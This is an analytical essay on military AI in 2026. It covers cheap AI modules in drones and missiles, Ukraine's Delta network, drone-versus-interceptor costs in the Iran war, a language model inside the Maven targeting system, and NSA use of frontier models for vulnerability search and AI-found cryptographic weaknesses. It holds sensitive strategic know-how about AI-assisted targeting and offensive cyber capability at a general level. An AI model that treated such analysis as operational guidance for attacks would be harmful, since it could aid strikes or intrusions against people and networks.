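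Investigators did identify the Jetson in the S-71M missile. Ukrainian military intelligence said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*. The missile also contained a Chinese camera used on the Geran-4 drone, parts of a seeker that homes in on radar signals, and components from the homing head of the much larger Kinzhal missile. Because the missile could have been guided in several ways, a successful strike would not show that the Jetson was responsible. The module plausibly corrects the missile's course using camera images, but this is an inference from the parts.

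Russia appears to be using autonomous guidance more widely in more recent attacks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that autonomously guided drones struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026. Citing research by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the investigators Molfar, she writes that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can find, select and strike a target on their own. Dozens of jet-powered drones also attacked in daylight that week, even though they work better at night. Analysts think Russia was using the flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

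These finds support the argument that an army can put useful AI on hardware it can buy, even under sanctions. The Institute for the Study of War's judgement about scale is now 18 months old, and the Kyiv attack makes it less reliable. But Ukraine has Jetsons too, including those aboard the more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones that the manufacturer Quantum Systems has sent there. The wrecks don't show whether Russia gained more from the technology than Ukraine did.

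### Delta and the value of combat footage

Ukraine's most successful long-range drone depends heavily on human work before launch. CSIS reports that the Lyutyi may be responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route by itself, but an operator mainly controls the final approach. One operator said he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and air-defence positions. Routes for long-range drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. This supports the view that intelligence and planning can matter more than the computer in the weapon, although analysts did much of that intelligence and planning work.

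Much of Ukraine's own AI also runs outside the drone, in the Delta battle-management network. Delta takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text each day and displays the results on a digital map that most commanders can open on a phone or tablet. A connected system called Vezha streams drone video, and AI software helps pick out the streams that deserve attention, such as those showing many moving vehicles. Operators record what they see, and it appears on the map for units that can strike. CSIS found that people still did most of the identifying and recording.

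Zvook, another part of the network, connects listening stations that cost about $500 each and recognise drones and missiles by their sound. A detection usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds, and CSIS reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent. Many radars can therefore stay off, and hidden, until a station detects something. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its noise to train the model, and then updates every station remotely.

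A defence ministry team called Avengers does the same kind of work with images. In 2022 it trained models on footage from roadside cameras, which became much less useful once Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine. The team then built a large collection of drone footage, which volunteers and companies helped label. It set some images aside for testing, including images of tanks under camouflage and anti-drone nets. A drone manufacturer can request footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, then train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system.

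This footage could fill the kind of gaps in training data that held back Gupta and colleagues' warship detector. Unlike a Jetson, it can also give one side an advantage, because the enemy cannot buy it commercially. CSIS says that each side can copy the other's drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that if the war continues, it will become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, with AI recommending decisions to everyone from front-line units to the high command. He expects the side with more data and a better understanding of it to have the advantage then. Tsvok's organisation would build such a system, so he has an interest in this forecast, which has not yet been tested in battle.

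His second condition, understanding the data, is as important as the amount. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). One person watching for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years just to see it all, before labeling any of it. Much of the footage may show empty fields, and the roadside cameras show how quickly old pictures can become less useful. A smaller collection with good labels and recent camouflage could be more useful. If Beskrestnov and the analysts of the daytime attacks are right, Russia is also gathering data, so Ukraine cannot count on keeping its lead.

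Tsvok's claim partly supports both sides of the argument about chips. Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. But analysing video takes so much computing power that the Vezha team reserves its later analysis for the most difficult footage, such as high-altitude shots. The Institute for the Study of War also mentions reports that Ukraine lacks computing power and AI specialists. More data-centre chips would be useful, though small vision models do not need a frontier cluster.

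Larger models may be more useful for written intelligence. The Ukrainian system Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and sends them to Delta. Its founder, who sells the system, estimates that it reduces the human work by 99 percent. The Ukrainian military also uses Palantir software to combine intelligence and plan operations. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in May 2026 after meeting Palantir's chief executive that foreign partners could train their models on real data from the war, while Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner. A partner with far more computing power may be able to learn more from that data than Ukraine can alone.

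## Cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In Ukraine, both armies use much the same drones and modules, so it is hard to tell what either gains from them. In the 2026 Iran war, by contrast, Iran relied on cheap drones and ballistic missiles, while the United States used software that included a frontier language model to choose targets. The war therefore bears on both views, but the United States and Israel also had much stronger air forces, which makes the effects of these technologies hard to separate from those of air power.

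### February to December 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, and the first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The US called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. The heaviest bombing lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on April 8. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on April 13, lifted the blockade on June 18 after the US and Iran reached a deal, and restored it on July 14 when the deal collapsed. Fighting had resumed the week before. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that peace talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in March.

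### The price of stopping a Shahed

A Shahed-136 attack drone costs Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). A Patriot interceptor, which the US Army fires at aircraft and missiles, costs $4 million, according to Al Majalla's *Drones vs interceptors*. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, so firing one Patriot at a $20,000 Shahed gives a ratio of 200.

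Two interceptor drones are much cheaper. The Coyote costs $126,500, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News, and the Merops costs about $15,000. The table assumes that one interceptor destroys one Shahed. It includes the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that fighter jets also fired at drones.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio, $20,000 Shahed | Ratio, $35,000 Shahed | Ratio, $50,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
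| Patriot | $4 million | 200 | 114 | 80 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Only the Merops costs less than its target. If Iran could build a Shahed for $7,000, even a Merops would cost about twice as much. Misses also add to the defender's costs. For the defender to spend less than the attacker, a Merops has to hit at least 43 percent of the time against a $35,000 Shahed and 75 percent against a $20,000 one.

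The ratio leaves out the damage a drone would have done. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of US missile stocks at the April ceasefire, argues that firing a million-dollar missile is better than letting a drone through, though not a long-term solution. The United States had received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, the US Army's high-altitude missile defence system, so losing one to a Shahed would be far worse than firing a Patriot missile at the drone.

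The supply of interceptors may be a tighter limit than money. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told Fox News that capacity is even more important than low cost. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones in the first four days, worth $40 million to $100 million in total. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have cost $8 billion. The United States could afford that, but it would have used up 2,000 of the estimated 2,330 Patriots in its stockpile. Lockheed Martin delivered only 620 in 2025, a record year.

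### Why the interceptors ran low

Some analysts think this is roughly what happened. *The Attrition Advantage*, published in National Security Journal, describes Iran's method as attrition through accounting. Waves of cheap drones were supposed to use up expensive interceptors before Iran ran out of drones. David Santoro and Kimberly Lehn of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, wrote the piece. They say US destroyers stopped many of the drones, but only by firing missiles worth millions of dollars.

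CSIS, however, found that US forces rarely fired Patriots or the Navy's equivalent at cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. The defenders had too few cheap interceptors, so they mostly used guns on helicopters and planes, as well as air-to-air missiles such as the AMRAAM. By this account, the cost ratio in the most common exchange was far below 200 to 1, although an AMRAAM still costs at least 20 times as much as a Shahed.

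The Patriots were used mainly against ballistic missiles, of which Iran fired more than 500 in the first four days. CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles against these weapons. THAAD is designed to intercept only ballistic missiles, so Shaheds can't have caused the fall in its stock.

Estimates of the decline in US missile stocks vary. The International Institute for Strategic Studies used CSIS figures for the first 39 days, according to Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). The fighting in July used up more interceptors (Finley, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, 2026). Army Times (2026) published updated CSIS estimates that month. CNN gave different numbers in August, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot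 missile stocks* (2026).

| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for the 39 days to the ceasefire | 1,060–1,430 used, or 45–61% | 190–290 used, or 53–81% |
| CSIS, late July | About 65% used, fewer than 1,000 left | About 38% used, 234–278 left |
| CNN, August | About half used | Nearly 80% used |

The THAAD figures are hard to reconcile. The first row leaves between 70 and 170 interceptors out of about 360, but the July estimate is well above that range. The United States has received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, so CSIS must have revised its estimates of the original stock, the number fired or both. The Patriot figures are closer together and suggest that US forces used at least half of the Patriot stock.

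CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that restoring stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles will take three years or more. If US forces used 65 percent of 2,330 Patriots, they have about 1,500 to replace. At 620 a year that would take two and a half years, but about half of each year's production goes to allies, which would double the time unless production rises as planned. At the ceasefire, CSIS thought the United States had enough missiles for any plausible continuation of this war and that the danger lay in a war with China. In August, after more fighting, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) cited an official who said key stocks had become very small, but analysts still thought the country could escalate.

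### Shahed, Merops and LUCAS

The Shahed is a poor example of AI on cheap chips. Fortune (2026) describes it as a simple drone with a motorcycle-type engine and a load of explosives. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, and it doesn't have to recognise anything when it arrives. That is enough against fixed targets such as power stations and airbases. Its success therefore supports the argument about numbers, but provides little evidence about whether small AI models matter.

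AI on cheap hardware appeared mainly on the defending side. Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* describes the Merops as an AI-powered interceptor and reports that the United States sent thousands of them to the Middle East. Guiding a Merops by software is harder than guiding a Shahed, because the interceptor must find and follow a small moving aircraft. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper comparing AI chips with uranium, founded the company behind the Merops. A reliable count of Merops launches and hits in the Gulf would be better evidence for cheap AI than Iran's use of the Shahed.

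The United States also copied the Shahed. Its version, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles, but carries only a 40-pound warhead. US forces used some against Iran but, according to CSIS, did not have enough to match the salvos that Iran launched in this war or that Russia launches at Ukraine.

Whether the LUCAS drone is a bargain depends on the weapon it is compared with. Twenty-five of them cost $875,000 and together carry 1,000 pounds of explosive. A stealthy JASSM cruise missile delivers the same weight for $2.6 million. But a 1,000-pound bomb with a satellite guidance kit costs less than $100,000, and one large explosion can destroy a strong building that 25 small ones would only damage. However, an aircraft has to carry the bomb close to the target.

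US forces could do that once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defences. They relied heavily on long-range missiles in the first days, then switched to short-range weapons, which are cheaper and more plentiful. This was a kind of precise mass, since the bombs were cheap, accurate and numerous. But it depended on very expensive aircraft and on the costly missiles that cleared the way for them. This combination is close to the one Horowitz and Schwartz recommend.

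### Aircraft losses

The United States lost aircraft in this air campaign, in addition to the missiles it fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft reportedly lost or damaged by October 5. Forty-nine were drones, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers. The Reaper is a large drone that costs far more than a Shahed or a LUCAS.

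Iran appears to have hit about 20 of the 32 crewed aircraft, and 15 of those were on the ground in Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They included eight F-15 fighters with light damage, five tankers and an E-3, one of a small, ageing fleet of radar planes. The list does not separate drone attacks from missile attacks, so it's unclear how much of this damage came from cheap weapons. The clearest case of a drone hit is an Apache helicopter that crashed off Iran in June. According to Bickerton, US officials told CBS News that an Iranian drone appeared to have hit it.

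Iran did not directly cause nine of the remaining losses. Friendly fire brought down three F-15s over Kuwait, and US troops blew up two transport planes and four small helicopters during a rescue inside Iran. The other three crewed aircraft were in accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated equipment losses up to August 1 at $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion. The lower figure would buy about 54,000 LUCAS drones.

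AI may have reduced US aircraft losses. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, told senators that a system that collects intelligence and passes it to crews had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). US forces had used it since the first day to help Reapers and crewed planes avoid Iranian threats. Iran still destroyed dozens of Reapers, and without an estimate of losses had the tool not been used, we cannot tell how many aircraft it saved.

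### Language models inside Maven

AI played a larger part in choosing what to bomb. The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map, and US Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer vision models search drone video and satellite images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An operator picks one, and the software compares distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft and weapons that could reach it. The operator can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

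None of these steps needs a language model. Palantir later added one to Maven through a partnership with Anthropic, announced in November 2024. Anthropic's Claude has since done Maven's language work, despite a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, described two main uses for a language model. Analysts can discuss a situation with it to help them interpret the enemy's intentions and develop possible plans. They can also use it to search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time, such as trucks from several suspected launch sites repeatedly returning to the same warehouse.

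Press reports say that in Iran the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to The Decoder, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, it also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. These tasks make up much of a strike package, the plan that matches targets with aircraft, weapons and times. But the reports do not distinguish what Claude did from what Palantir's other software did. CSIS describes the part that ranks aircraft and weapons as a recommendation algorithm, which need not involve a language model.

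### From 5,000 targets to 333 strikes a day

Steckler reports that the US military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS gives the same tenfold and fivefold gains, but this adds little support because both accounts seem to rely on the same anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models.

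Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, he said that finding a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 Iraq war, but took one person two weeks in 2026. That would cut the labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300.

Better evidence of labour savings comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000 people. The exercises took place before Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic, so most or all of this hundredfold saving came from combining data and from computer vision. Frontier models may have added to the saving since then.

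US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 39 days, an average of about 333 a day. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle about 15 times the average number struck. Even computer vision alone, at 1,000 a day, would have handled three times the average. For most of the campaign, the limit was probably the supply of aircraft, crews and weapons, or of targets worth hitting.

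This comparison is rough, because analysts discard many possible targets and may need to check the same one several times before an attack. Average capacity also matters less than speed when a target is about to move. A crew can fire a missile from a truck and drive away, so finding the truck in minutes rather than hours could determine whether a strike hits it.

After a week, Iran was launching 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles than at the start of the war. The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude were reducing Iran's ability to strike back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. If so, frontier AI helped destroy cheap weapons before launch, which costs much less than shooting them down. But a strong air force would have destroyed many launchers without a language model, and Iran may have saved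 weapons for a long war. It was still launching drones and missiles in December. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

### Mistakes

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had been part of a military complex, as Al-Monitor reports, so outdated records are a plausible cause.

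Human planners have also bombed buildings because of old records, so the strike does not show that AI chose the school. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, a faster targeting system that relies on the database will pass the error on sooner. A capable model might detect children in recent pictures, but only if someone had given it the pictures and instructed it to check them.

People are supposed to catch such errors. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot and that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to RTÉ. But reviewers can have very little time for each target. If a team of 20, as in the army exercises, divided 1,000 targets between them over a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets, each would get less than three. The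 teams in this war were probably larger, and they had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, which allowed more time for review but also more time for the information to go out of date.

US forces also struggled to identify their own aircraft. On December 4, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Mehr news agency credited Iranian air defences, but two days later US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment. The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches. Nothing links it to Maven, but it suggests that cheap drones can also cause harm by giving pilots more objects to identify quickly.

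### Faster strikes without strategic success

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. He compares the campaign with the Vietnam War, in which American aircraft flew hundreds of thousands of attack missions and the totals proved a very poor measure of success. Events since his paper appeared in August support him. Iran still refuses to give up its highly enriched uranium, and in November it repeatedly attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war.

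Without language models, US forces would probably have hit the same kinds of targets, perhaps more slowly, and slower bombing would hardly have made Iran more willing to surrender its uranium. AI made the strikes more efficient, but a shortage of strikes was apparently not the problem, so most of the blame belongs to the strategy rather than frontier AI.

That defence creates a problem for those who think frontier compute decides wars, because they expect the best models to improve strategy as well as targeting, and the United States had an enormous lead over Iran in both models and chips. If planners used Claude mainly to find and rank targets, the war did not test whether a model could have found a better strategy or warned that bombing would not achieve the government's aims. If they also asked it for such advice, the result is more damaging to the view that frontier compute decides wars.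 Either way, the war is good evidence against the belief that the models of early 2026 already gave their owner a decisive advantage. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's claim, which concerns far more capable systems.

Iran's drones did not protect its leaders or prevent 13,000 strikes, and much of the damage to US stocks came from its ballistic missiles. But Iran could settle for smaller aims, such as surviving and making the war expensive. In the strait, a modest risk of being hit is enough to keep many tankers away, so Iran does not have to defeat the US Navy. Cheap weapons suit that purpose well, though Iran's coastline contributes as much to this advantage as its drones do.

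## Cyber operations and code-breaking with frontier models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies break into computers to steal information or to stop the machines from working. Cheap weapons can often replace the sabotage, because a drone that hits a power station also cuts off the electricity, but they are a poor substitute for espionage. Iran's drones could threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, but no number of them would have let Iran read the US Navy's messages, as a cyber operation might. If frontier models let their owner read secrets that no one else can, they provide a military effect that more drones could not.

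### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. For both jobs it looks for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let outsiders do things the owner never intended. If the agency finds one in a widely used product, it can tell the maker, who then repairs it for everyone, including US enemies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign computers that run the same product.

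Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at this search, and the NSA kept using them after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over limits on military use. In June 2026, Ferreira relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, 2026). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

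A New York Times article from August, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), gives a fuller account. Officials told the Times that the NSA had Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It was also measuring whether the model could get into highly protected foreign systems. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, and a former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

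These are tests and searches, and the article describes no attack that changed a battle. The officials also wanted to keep the model and gave no figures for how much it had found. Still, the NSA can compare the model with its own skilled hackers, so its eagerness is some evidence that the model is useful. The agency has since asked for access to more models, and *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new ones.

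States could already carry out major cyber operations without frontier models. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Jen Easterly, who then ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, worries that AI will amplify abilities like these. In that case, frontier models would help states do more of what trained people already do, and do it faster. The models are more likely to provide a new capability in code-breaking, where they have found weaknesses that specialists had missed.

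### The findings of December 2026

When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on a secret key, which they use to scramble their messages. Because someone may be listening, they agree on the key using public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In RSA, the best-known method, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper would have to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that recovering them is hard. Cryptographers trust RSA because decades of attempts to find a fast way have failed, so a model that is better at mathematics could undermine that trust quickly.

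Two earlier results suggested this might happen. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. On November 30, the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new US encryption standards. Neither result threatened systems in use.

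In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been there because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public.

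The two companies told the US government about their discoveries before telling the public, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, which the agencies assessed as posing no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the two companies say the algorithms don't share the weaknesses. The mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

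Some of the confusion was about which algorithms are weak. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography (post reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and accepts larger RSA keys as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Prince may simply have been cautious.

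Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On December 3, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's paper of November 30. He would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His confirmation strengthens the claim because his agency, unlike AI companies, does not gain from a reputation for powerful models.

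### How much computing a weakness requires

A weakness in an encryption algorithm may reduce the work needed to read a message but still leave it impractical. The table shows how long four hypothetical attacks would take on a frontier cluster of 250,000 H200s and on a single Jetson Orin Nano. It assumes one step of the attack per chip operation, which is generous to the attacker.

| Steps needed | 250,000 H200s | One Jetson Orin Nano |
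|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 billion years | 160 quadrillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 years | 600 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 20 minutes | 570 years |
| 2⁶⁰ | A thousandth of a second | 5 hours |

A flaw in a cipher that cut the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major mathematical result but useless for intelligence work. If the flaw cut the work to 2⁶⁰ steps, anyone who knew the method could use it on a $399 Jetson module. Frontier compute matters most between these two cases, at around 2⁸⁰ steps, though 10,000 Jetsons costing $4 million could still finish in three weeks if the work divides easily. A frontier cluster's advantage would then be speed, which is essential for reading that night's orders but not for reading a submarine's design.

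The companies have not disclosed where their findings fall on this scale. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thinks will remain "the domain of national security". His remark could mean an attack takes a great deal of computing, or just that very few people know the method.

### What the finding is worth to an intelligence agency

Signals intelligence is the collection and study of an enemy's communications. An agency that can break a common encryption algorithm can read intercepted traffic without hacking into each target's computer, so there is no intrusion for the target to detect. It can also read old traffic that it has stored, and the NSA warns that adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

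Suppose a navy sends an encrypted submarine design in 2027, and a rival that stored the message learns to decrypt it in 2030. If the design has to stay secret for 30 years, the rival gets it 27 years too early. Changing algorithms in 2029 would not help, because the rival already has its copy. An order from 2027 to move a missile battery at dawn would be worthless by 2030. Stored traffic is therefore much more useful for learning about weapons programmes, spies and long-term plans than for fighting battles.

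Intelligence agencies also have to find the useful messages among those they decrypt. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A country with a lot of computing power could gain an advantage at this stage even if its rivals could decrypt just as much.

The advantage ends for new messages when the target changes algorithms. Many organisations had begun switching before December because they feared quantum computers. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Other dates come from Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and the companies and reporters already named.

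| Systems | Date for the switch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 | Otto |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Google's own systems | 2029 | Otto |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Martin |
| Important US federal systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for digital signatures | Matishak and Martin |
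| All US federal systems | 2030, or 2035 | Otto; Matishak and Martin |

Otto gives a different final date from Matishak and Martin, though both sources cite an executive order from 2026. Matishak and Martin give more detail, and the 2030 deadline for important systems may explain the difference. Some equipment will miss every deadline because its owners can't update it and have to replace it. Armed forces keep ships and aircraft for decades, so they probably have more of this equipment than most owners.

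The NSA's public warning reached China and Russia too. If their forces also change algorithms, the agency loses access that it might have had for years. American officials presumably decided that the United States had more to protect than to steal, or that the secret would not last.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whose comments Willison (2026) reproduced in July, thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is replacing its public-key algorithms anyway. This would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that the replacements rely on. Anthropic's November paper makes that possibility a little less remote. The company found no practical attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of the replacements, but it is now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. A single weakness loses its value as systems change, but a country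 whose models kept finding new ones first could renew its advantage.

### Other laboratories and cheaper models

Such a country would need a lasting lead, and the December findings suggest that a lead may not last, since two companies made them separately, apparently within a few months. They may have found the same weakness, which would suggest that it is not very hard to find, or different ones, which would suggest that there are several. Either way, a third laboratory with similar models could probably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warn that American laboratories are not the only ones.

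Code-breaking still takes substantial resources. Both companies have some of the largest clusters in the world and used models that they had not released. But American experts estimate that China's best models are six months or less behind. If a Chinese laboratory needed six months to repeat the work, it would finish around the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own switch then, but Britain's deadline for its most important systems is more than three years later. For much of that time, America and China might be able to read some of each other's traffic.

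Ordinary hacking depends even less on the best model. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers using cheap open models had become faster and more persistent without new methods. That month, the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies discovered a breach that exposed some unclassified information but no classified material. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the hackers may have used an AI tool called Artex, and that investigators suspect China but have not confirmed it.

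In a letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare because AI was making advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). But they also described a "defenders' window" for repairing old weaknesses (quoted in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

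RAND's report on four competitions argues that AI may come to favour defenders by reducing flaws in new software. A developer can run a model over a program before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait for the release. The benefit depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the developer repairs 90, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the rest. If the developer repairs 99, the chance falls to 10 percent.

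The calculation assumes that each flaw is equally hard for everyone to find. In practice, a defender who uses the same model as the attacker will tend to repair the flaws that the attacker would have found. An attacker with a better model could find the rest, so a lead at the frontier would still be valuable, though the defender can reduce that lead by getting access to a good model early. RAND's argument is also about new software. A force that runs old programs on equipment it cannot update benefits little, and would find the report's advice on cyber resilience, which Burdette summarises, more useful.

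### From networks to the battlefield

A cyberattack that supports a battle has to work at a particular time. Suppose an air force wants to blind a radar network for an hour. Its hackers have to find a flaw, get in, stay hidden until the attack and then cause the right failure on schedule. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the operation succeeds about 6 percent of the time. A model that always finds a flaw only doubles that to 12.5 percent. If it also raised the chance of success at each of the other three steps to 80 percent, the operation would succeed about half the time. Finding flaws, the best-known ability of Mythos, is much less useful in battle than the ability to carry out a whole operation reliably.

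Cheap weapons such as basic Shaheds and fibre-optic drones also give hackers little to attack, because they use no radio link. Hackers would have more success against the computers behind the drones, such as those that run factories, plan missions or distribute software. If thousands of drones run the same program, hackers could disable them all through one flaw. Large numbers would then give no protection, which would seriously weaken the argument for precise mass. But hackers would need a way to reach the drones, and forces that use many designs and change their software often are harder to disable in this way.

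Forces that depend on networks have the most to lose from cyberattacks. An intruder who altered or delayed the data in Maven could do far more damage than one who got into a single drone. A country that builds its military power on frontier models therefore gives its enemies a more valuable target and has to use part of its computing power to defend it.

Iran offers a rough test of how much cyber power can achieve. The NSA had Mythos and was looking for weaknesses in Iranian networks, yet Iran was still launching drones and missiles in December. The test is far from conclusive, because the United States may have held back its best methods or used them for spying that never became public. For now, frontier models in cyberspace mostly help a military learn about the enemy and protect its own systems. Both can help win a war, but commanders still need interceptors to stop an attack by a hundred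 Shahed drones.

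## How fast frontier abilities reach cheap hardware

American laboratories may be the first to find weaknesses in codes, but Chinese models are only months behind. If an ability that takes a frontier cluster to create can run on a cheap module a few months later, both views are partly right. Who gets the ability first would depend on frontier compute, but using it in large numbers would depend on commodity hardware, so how long the lead lasts would matter more than having one.

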